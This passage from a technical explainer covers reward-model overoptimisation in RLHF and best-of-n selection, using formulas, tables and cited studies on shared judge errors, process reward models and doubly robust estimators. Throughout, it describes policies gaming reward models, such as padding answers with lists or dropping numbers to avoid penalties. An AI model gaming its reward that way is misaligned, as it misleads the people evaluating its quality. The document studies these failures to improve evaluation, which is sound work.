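| Score | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The combined method reduced the loss at large n on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model's score entirely worked better, which shows that the score had become very misleading. Some of the benefit may come from penalizing responses that lack the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the solution lacked the required answer format. The method needs a trained predictor and two extra network passes for each response, though the passes can run in parallel.

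Using such a penalty to compare two policies can introduce a new bias. If the predictor was trained on the reference policy's responses, it may treat a fine-tuned policy's responses as unfamiliar and lower their scores even when they are better. Training it on responses from both policies would reduce this bias.

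## What if the reward model that trained or selected the answers also judges them?

Suppose a developer trains a policy against a reward model, uses the same reward model to pick the best of eight answers, and then reports the average score of the answers it picked. The reward model's errors affect this result at three points. Training makes overrated responses more common, selection favours the most overrated of the eight, and the final score includes the overrating as if it were quality. Testing on more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the overrating.

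### How training and selection inflate the score

If the reward model's errors average zero over the reference policy's responses, they cancel out in the average score of that policy's single samples. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they are good or just overrated, so the errors no longer cancel out in the trained policy's average score.

Suppose quality and error are again independent and normally distributed among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Because the optimal policy under RLHF weights each response in proportion to exp(r/β), training shifts both averages and leaves their spread unchanged:

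$$\text{gain in score}=\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}{\beta},\qquad \text{gain in quality}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\beta}.$$

If both standard deviations and β equal 1, the score rises by two points and quality by one. The other point comes from exploiting the reward model's errors, and it appears even in single samples.

A second reward model may give a better estimate. Suppose its errors are as large as the first model's and have correlation ρ with them. Its scores then show a gain of 1 + ρ from training and 1.01(1 + ρ) from best-of-8 selection by the first reward model. The table compares three judges, with each gain measured relative to a single answer from the reference policy.

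| Judge | Gain from training | Further gain from best-of-8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reward model with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Second reward model with partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.51 | 3.01 |
| The reward model used for training and selection | 2.00 | 2.01 | 4.01 |

The first row also gives the true gains in quality, because a judge whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's is noisy but unbiased. If a judge shares half of the variation in the reward model's errors, half of the exploitation appears as improvement in its scores.

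In this example, the selection gain is the same for both policies, so giving each of them eight samples cancels it. The gain from training remains, and the original reward model would still score the fine-tuned policy two points higher when its true lead is one point.

### Errors that a second reward model shares

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early attempt to measure this effect. The researchers split the preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the one not used to train the policies gave lower scores. The researchers warned that the test was inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same ways.

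Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied what causes such shared failures. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences.

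Each reward model selected the best of several responses, and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average gain from best-of-8 over a single sample, in reward points, for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Scorer of the selected response | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| The selector itself | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Reward models from the same pretrained model | 1.33 | 1.14 |
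| Reward models from other pretrained models | 1.13 | 1.05 |

The selector's estimate of the gain was 31% higher than that of the most independent scorers on summarisation, and 22% higher on dialogue. Scoring with reward models that shared the selector's pretraining removed only about 44% of this excess on summarisation and 58% on dialogue. The figures in the last row may still be too high, because all the reward models had the same architecture and were trained on the same preference data.

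Two reward models built on different pretrained models chose the same summary out of eight only 50% of the time, compared with 66% for two built on the same pretrained model. Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs can therefore select different responses, and their similar accuracy doesn't show how independent their errors are.

The choice of evaluator mattered more after reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. Further optimisation lowered the win rate in more cases when PaLM 2 was the evaluator. Evaluation with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences can therefore miss some of the exploitation.

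### Ensembles and panels of judges

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to analyse best-of-n selection. Selection by the ensemble can exploit exactly the error that remains after averaging.

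The judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge overrates bulleted responses by one point. The scores would be identical if those responses really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't prove that they are accurate, and disagreement measures only the errors they don't share.

Selecting answers with an ensemble of reward models still helps. Eisenstein and colleagues used five reward models together to choose the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summaries beat single samples 90.0% of the time when the five came from different pretrained models and 87.3% when they came from the same one, compared with an average of 85.3% for individual reward models. The larger T5 model judged these comparisons, but ensembles also did better than single reward models when PaLM 2 was the judge.

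But ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members extrapolated in the same way to responses unlike their training data.

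More recent experiments with unrelated models found similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a policy on the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of them the policy itself. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces the problem if the reward models are unbiased, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base model often share mistakes.

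Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine language models from seven families judged the logical relationship between short texts, and the majority label of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula above then gives an effective panel size of

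$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the vote was 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous text. However, the effective panel size was also about two on pairs of responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2.

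Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with classifier-like "decision models", which output probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On criteria with graded ratings, the two agreed more with each other than with human labels. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a small language-model judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds for choosing those cases.

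### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Grading with an answer key avoids this circularity, because the key doesn't depend on the reward model. But the key usually covers only the final answer, so a selector can score well without recognising good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen found this problem in process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

Zhang and colleagues trained one process reward model on automatic labels. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. These labels can be wrong because a completion may recover from a bad step. They trained a second model on PRM800K, a dataset of human-labelled steps.

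The team tested both on best-of-8 accuracy and on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 65.5 | 40.2 |
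| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on automatic labels scored slightly higher on best-of-8 but 16 points lower on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors. Its best-of-8 lead is weak evidence that it selects better answers, since most of the difference comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math. The ProcessBench gap matters more because best-of-8 accuracy did not reveal it.

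This is partly because policies often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The Qwen team checked a sample of correct answers by hand and found many with errors in the working, especially on harder problems. A reward model that detects these errors may reject a solution whose final answer is right and choose one whose answer is wrong. This lowers best-of-8 accuracy, even though the reward model correctly detected the faulty reasoning in the first solution.

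ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with a correct answer and at least one wrong step. The model trained on human labels located the error in 38% of these solutions, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of problems. None of the seven process reward models from other developers exceeded 28%. For four of the seven, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the solutions tested. The lowest score largely determines a solution's overall score, so these models were often judging the answer instead of the reasoning.

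The two goals are compatible. Zhang and colleagues kept only the training examples on which the automatic labels and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples scored 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, higher than both earlier models on each test.

The same weakness affects comparisons of policies. If fine-tuning makes a policy more likely to guess answers or skip steps it can't justify, final-answer accuracy at best-of-8 may rise while the quality of the solutions falls. A process reward model that doesn't penalize such solutions would not reveal the problem, particularly if the policy was trained on its scores.

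### Scoring solutions without the question

Reward models can also select good solutions without seeing the problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among eight mathematical solutions when given the correct question, no question, or a question that belonged to a different solution. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, in per cent.

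| Policy and reward model | One answer | Best-of-8, correct question | Best-of-8, no question | Best-of-8, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, selection by the reward models retained between 61% and 89% of the improvement over a single answer. Removing the question reduced the improvement by two to three points for the Llama policy and by less than one point for the Qwen policy. Substituting a wrong question eliminated the whole improvement in three of the four cases.

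Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is complete and consistent, rather than whether it follows from the question. The results with the wrong question fit this view, because a mismatched question makes every solution look inconsistent. But solutions often restate the problem, so a reward model may infer most of a missing question. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that reward models ignore the question when they have it.

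A policy trained on a reward model that prefers consistent solutions could learn to write tidy solutions to a slightly different problem from the one posed. The reward model would overrate these solutions during training, selection and evaluation. Another reward model with the same preference would overrate them too, so using it as a check would not expose the error.

### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

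A small number of trusted labels can remove a judge's bias from an average, even if the judge remains unreliable on individual responses. Suppose the judge predicts an outcome m̂_i for the selected response to each of P prompts, and the evaluator obtains the true outcome v_i for a random subset of L prompts. The corrected average is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\hat m_i+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\in\text{labelled}}(v_i-\hat m_i).$$

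The first term is the judge's average over all prompts, and the second is minus its average error on the labelled prompts. Each policy needs its own correction, because training may have increased the judge's errors on one policy's responses.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 82% of a fine-tuned policy's best-of-8 answers and 76% of the reference policy's on 5,000 prompts. Trusted labels for 1,000 answers from each policy show that the judge overrates the fine-tuned policy by seven percentage points and the reference policy by two. The corrected accuracies are 75% and 74%, so the lead falls from six points to one. If the judge disagrees with the labels on 11% of the fine-tuned policy's answers and 8% of the reference policy's, the 95% interval for the corrected lead is about ±3 points. The lead could therefore be anywhere from about −2 to 4 points, which excludes a six-point lead but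 leaves it unclear which policy is better.

This method requires labels for the selected answers. A company may instead have logs of ordinary single answers that record whether each one solved the user's problem. Best-of-8 would have returned those answers with different probabilities, so their average outcome doesn't tell the company the average outcome under best-of-8.

### The doubly robust estimator

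Schweisthal and colleagues developed an estimator for this situation. It uses P logged prompts, each with one response y_i from the policy and an observed outcome v_i. For each prompt, the evaluator generates M further responses without observing their outcomes. A selector scores all the responses, and a reward estimator m̂ predicts their outcomes. The best-of-n estimate is

$$\hat V_n=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big[\hat m_n(x_i)+\hat w_n(x_i,y_i)\big(v_i-\hat m(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

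The calculation has three steps:

1. **Predict the result.** m̂_n(x_i) is the average predicted outcome of the winner over all sets of n responses from the pool, including the logged one. This is the subset estimator with predictions in place of the evaluator's marks.
2. **Weight the logged response.** ŵ_n estimates how much more likely best-of-n is to return this response than a single sample is. If the response outscores L of the M additional responses and there are no ties, the weight is n·C(L, n−1)/C(M, n−1).
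3. **Correct the prediction.** The estimator multiplies the difference between the observed and predicted outcomes by this weight and adds the result to the prediction.

With n = 8 and M = 64, a logged response that outscores 60 of the others has a weight of 5.0, and one that outscores 32 has a weight of 0.04. If the higher-scoring response had a predicted success rate of 0.9 but failed, it would contribute a correction of −4.5. The estimate for one prompt can therefore fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but such values balance out over many prompts.

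The correction works because the weights convert an average over single samples into an average over best-of-n responses. If v(x, y) is the expected outcome of a response, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\big(v(x,y)-\hat m(x,y)\big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(n)}}\big[v(x,y)-\hat m(x,y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the prediction error on best-of-n responses, so adding it to the prediction gives the true value. The ratio depends only on the response's rank among samples, so the estimator doesn't need response probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

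A doubly robust estimator normally gives the right result on average if either its predictions or its weights are right. Here the weights are right on average by design, so a poor reward estimator makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. This holds as long as neither the reward estimator nor the selector was trained on the logged outcomes, even if they are the same model.

The team first tested the estimator on a synthetic problem with 24 responses. Eight were rare and poor, but the selector scored them 0.65 too high and the reward estimator overrated them by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of 300 runs used 4,096 logged outcomes. The table compares three estimates at n = 8.

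| Estimate | Average bias | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only ("plug-in") | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Weighted outcomes only | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |

The plug-in estimate was wrong by about five percentage points, yet its interval was only 0.3 points wide. The doubly robust interval was about half as wide as the one from weighted outcomes alone. At n = 256, the plug-in bias grew to 36.9 points. The doubly robust estimate remained almost unbiased, but its interval widened to 45.5 points.

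### Results on GSM8K

The GSM8K experiments used three policies with 2 to 4 billion parameters and two reward models as selectors. For each of 3,973 problems, the team revealed whether one randomly chosen response was correct and used only the scores of the other 511. The reward estimator converted the selector's own score into a probability of being correct, so the plug-in estimate used the same reward model to select the answers and to judge them.

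When n was 4 or more, the plug-in intervals never contained the true accuracy for any of the six combinations of policy and selector. The doubly robust intervals contained it close to 95% of the time for most values of n. At n = 256 this fell to between 75% and 90%, although the bias was less than one percentage point.

Precision is the main difficulty at large n, because a few logged responses receive nearly all the weight. At n = 256, the 3,973 outcomes carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. With continuous scores, that number would be about 930 at n = 8. At n = 256, the doubly robust estimate had a larger typical error than the plug-in estimate for all six combinations, because its noise was larger than the plug-in's bias.

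Schweisthal and colleagues also used the estimates to choose n. Picking the n with the highest estimate favours values of n whose estimates happen to be too high. Their safer rule takes the estimated improvement over single samples for each n, subtracts a margin for uncertainty to get a lower confidence bound, and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the rule keeps n = 1. In large samples, the margin is wide enough for all the bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence.

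The table gives the change in accuracy compared with single samples, in percentage points, on 1,319 separate test problems.

| Selector and policy | Always n = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 |
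| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 |

The lower bound reduced the losses with OASST, the weaker selector, but gave up some of the gains with Skywork. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where no n above 1 helped, the share of runs that chose a harmful n fell from 73% to 14%. That was still above the intended 5%, probably because the intervals were too narrow at large n. Allowing n up to 512 raised the share to 33%, so it is safer to consider only values of n that the logs can support.

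The estimator needs logged outcomes from the policy under evaluation. Outcomes for the reference policy's answers can be used to estimate that policy's best-of-8 accuracy, but they can't reliably be used to estimate the accuracy of a fine-tuned policy, which gives different answers with different errors, so comparing the two policies requires outcomes for both. An evaluator who can choose which answers to label should usually label the best-of-8 winners directly, since a thousand labels on winners are more informative than a thousand on ordinary answers. The doubly robust method is most useful when the outcomes already exist or when the evaluator wants to compare many values of n.

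### What human audits add

The outcomes must also measure what matters. In the GSM8K experiments, the outcome was whether the answer matched the reference, so the corrected estimates would still count a solution with flawed reasoning as a success if its answer matched. The Qwen team had to check solutions by hand to find out how common this was. For open-ended questions with no reference answer, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a rigorous test of whether the policy has really improved, in which people compare versions from different stages of training.

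A stronger reward model is a poor substitute for this audit. Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers treat one imperfect scorer as the truth, its random errors look like errors shared by all the other judges. Using two trusted sources with independent errors would solve this problem, but two learned scorers may not qualify. The two that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

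A human audit should include randomly chosen prompts on which the automatic judges agree, because reviewing only the disputed cases would miss the errors that all the judges share. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they still differed from the human majority on 9% of items.

People should also compare several responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose among answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs.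 In a best-of-2 test, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

Auditors who don't know which policy wrote each answer can check facts and reasoning steps, and note changes in style such as the increased use of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A few hundred answers are enough to detect a common form of exploitation, but ranking two policies that differ by one or two points takes far more. Rare failures may not appear in the sample.

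## Does a gain under best-of-n predict the gain from training?

Developers often want a reward model for training a policy as well as for selecting answers. The surest test is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is a substitute that needs less compute, because it favours high-scoring responses without changing any weights and the same stored responses can be used to test every reward model. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 but only 17 with reinforcement learning.

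Experiments so far suggest that best-of-n can expose very bad reward models but can't reliably show which of the better ones will train the best policy.

### Selection and training as reweightings of one policy

The optimal policy under RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), while best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's percentile. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that best-of-n is a special case of the RLHF solution. With continuous scores,

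$$n\,u^{n-1}=n\exp\left(\frac{\log u}{1/(n-1)}\right),$$

so best-of-n is the policy that RLHF would aim for if the reward were log u and the penalty strength β were 1/(n − 1). At n = 8, β is 1/7. A larger n corresponds to a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The reward log u penalises bad answers heavily but varies little among good ones. It rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that log u is harder to exploit than an ordinary reward because it has this shape and does not depend on the scale of the scores.

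Ordinary RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose two reward models rank every response identically, but the second one's scores are a tenth as far apart. Best-of-8 selects the same responses with either model. If the first model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, the optimal RLHF policy gains one standard deviation with the first model and 0.1 standard deviations with the second.

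Soft best-of-n, which selects a response at random but favours high scores, comes closer to RLHF. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed selection strength, the method's KL divergence from the RLHF optimum shrinks at a rate of 1/n. Plain best-of-n instead keeps moving towards the highest-scoring responses as n grows.

Both formulas also describe ideal policies. Best-of-n reaches its ideal by construction and uses the reward model to score responses to the test prompt. Training has to reach its ideal through many small weight updates, and what the policy learns on the training prompts has to generalize to new ones.

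The main early evidence for using best-of-n in place of training comes from Stiennon and colleagues. They found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at equal average reward, although the trained policy was further from the initial model in KL divergence. They raised the average reward by increasing n for best-of-n and by weakening the KL penalty for training. But they did not publish the data behind this comparison, and Gao and colleagues later found that the two methods could give different gold rewards at the same proxy reward.

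Matching by reward is also practical only when the gain from training is modest. If training raised a normally distributed score by five standard deviations, best-of-n would need about two million samples per prompt to match it.

### A perfect ranking can still train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no selector can do better on the same n samples than a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly. Such a model always gives its highest score to the best sample, regardless of the gaps between scores.

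In training, they do. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, sample responses and shift probability towards those that score above the policy's average. In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable parameter θ_y, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ_y). If V is the policy's average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

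If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, r(y) − V is close to zero for each of them. For the unlikely responses, π(y) is close to zero. Every term is therefore small, and the policy barely changes.

The variance of the reward over the policy's own responses measures how well the scores separate the likely ones. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples:

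$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. They conclude that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), if the other quantities in the bound stay the same. Cutting the variance 1,000-fold would raise this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward used for training.

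A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have low variance, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that misranks almost every pair but scores a single good response far above the rest. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so they also ran experiments with real language models.

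They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth used the true reward with the differences between scores compressed, which kept the correct ranking but lowered the variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by a constant would also change the variance. The table shows some of these reward models.

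| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 |
| Learned, half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Training on one learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward, but only for about the first two passes through the training prompts. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall.

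After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The exact sizes of these correlations mean little, because they come from a few reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow. But best-of-n cannot distinguish the true reward from its compressed version, because both select the same responses.

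High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best of the four also depended on the policy being trained, so a reward model that trains one policy well may be a poor choice for another.

### Errors that speed up training

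Some scoring errors can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that policy-gradient training can get stuck on mediocre responses, and that scoring those responses too low can prevent this.

In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best response, 10% for the mediocre one and 89% for the rest, its average reward is −0.80. By the formula above, the parameter of the mediocre response rises at a rate of 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, and that of the best response at only 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018. The mediocre response soon takes most of the probability, and the policy's average reward approaches 0.8. The best response then has a small advantage and a tiny probability, so the policy almost stops improving.

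If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, training would move probability straight to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof treats responses as unrelated. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the error may bring no benefit.

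Best-of-8 would rank these two reward models in the opposite order. With the starting probabilities above, selecting by the true reward gives an average true reward of 0.11. Selecting by the erroneous reward, with ties broken at random, gives −0.68, because that reward scores the mediocre response the same as the bad ones. Selection can only choose from the eight sampled responses, while training can keep improving the policy until the best response becomes common.

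A similar problem arises when developers give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding only responses that met both could work better. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

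Other scoring errors have a negligible effect over a limited period of training because the wrongly scored responses are very unlikely at the start. Best-of-n with a large n may still find and select such a response.

### What happened when researchers trained the policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models' test results with people's opinions of the trained policies. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of nine reward models, they built a training set by pairing the response it scored highest for each prompt with a randomly chosen one. They used DPO to train one policy on each set and entered the nine policies in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

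All nine policies were trained on best-of-16 selections. The best had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, but four scored between 1172 and 1176, so training with their reward models produced no detectable improvement.

The team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, reached a correlation of 0.77 with these results. The best predictor was how often a reward model agreed with individual human votes. Its accuracy in reproducing people's overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no correlation with the results, so a reward model that ranks policies well isn't necessarily good for training one. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

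The benchmark also includes best-of-n tests with up to 32 responses per prompt on tasks with checkable answers. Averaged over the tasks, these results correlated well with the trained policies' scores, but accuracy at telling correct from incorrect responses in pairs correlated more strongly. Frick and colleagues suggest that best-of-n results may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to overoptimisation than DPO.

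Nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 among nine cases runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures before identifying the best, and tested only one starting policy and one training method.

Malik and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for RewardBench 2, because they used the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model for best-of-16 and as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Each figure in the table is an average benchmark score. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

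| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, similar training prompts | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor at ranking responses | 3 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, different training prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on a Llama model | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama were the best selectors, but training with them produced some of the weakest policies. Training with the best selector raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Among the nine reward models in the first row, best-of-16 results varied by almost six points, while the trained policies scored within 1.2 points of each other.

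Across all 17 reward models, the published scores for best-of-16 and reinforcement learning have a correlation of 0.85. Without the three poor reward models in the second row, the correlation is −0.54. The high overall correlation therefore arises mostly because best-of-n can identify reward models that are bad at both tasks. The team had trained some of these on deliberately reversed preferences.

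Malik and colleagues recommend building the reward model on a model from the same family as the policy. They repeated the affected runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, which may partly explain the gap. They reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide a later decline from overoptimisation.

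Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link in 2026. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the gain in true reward, again using another reward model's scores as the truth. They also tested an accuracy measure that ignores ranking errors among responses scoring below the policy's average, since such errors rarely harm training. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative.

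### Training one sample to match the best of eight

Best-of-n should predict the gain from training most closely when the policy is trained to imitate best-of-n, which is called distillation. If distillation worked perfectly, one sample from the trained policy would be as good as the best of n from the original, and would score higher than one original sample under the selector with probability n/(n + 1).

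The simplest way to train a policy to imitate best-of-n is to fine-tune it on the selected responses. This minimises the KL divergence from best-of-n to the policy, which is large if the policy rarely gives responses that best-of-n often gives. The resulting policy can be too broad. Minimising the divergence in the other direction penalises responses that best-of-n rarely gives, but it can make the policy too narrow. Sessa and colleagues combine the two divergences.

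The test of the combined method used news summaries, T5 models and n = 8. The method brought the policy close to best-of-8 by both divergences, and it raised the percentile of the policy's responses about as much as the narrower method did. Fine-tuning on the selected summaries alone gave a smaller gain.

The share of the gain that a single sample keeps can be defined as

$$\frac{\text{trained policy's single sample}-\text{original single sample}}{\text{original best-of-}n-\text{original single sample}},$$

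where each term is an average score or a win rate against the original policy. For example, if a trained policy won 80% of comparisons with the original, it would have kept 30 of the 38.9 percentage points that best-of-8 adds, or 77%. Sessa and colleagues published training curves instead of this share, so their results show that distillation works without showing exactly how much it loses.

Gui and colleagues trained a policy on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, combining imitation of the best response with a preference loss on the pair. On a dialogue task, the policy's single samples closely matched best-of-8 in win rate and response length. This suggests that a single sample from a trained policy can keep most of the best-of-n gain, at least by the standard used for selection.

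Distillation doesn't necessarily prepare a policy for further selection. Chow and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the best of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. The model's best-of-n accuracy improved, but less than when they trained it directly for best-of-n.

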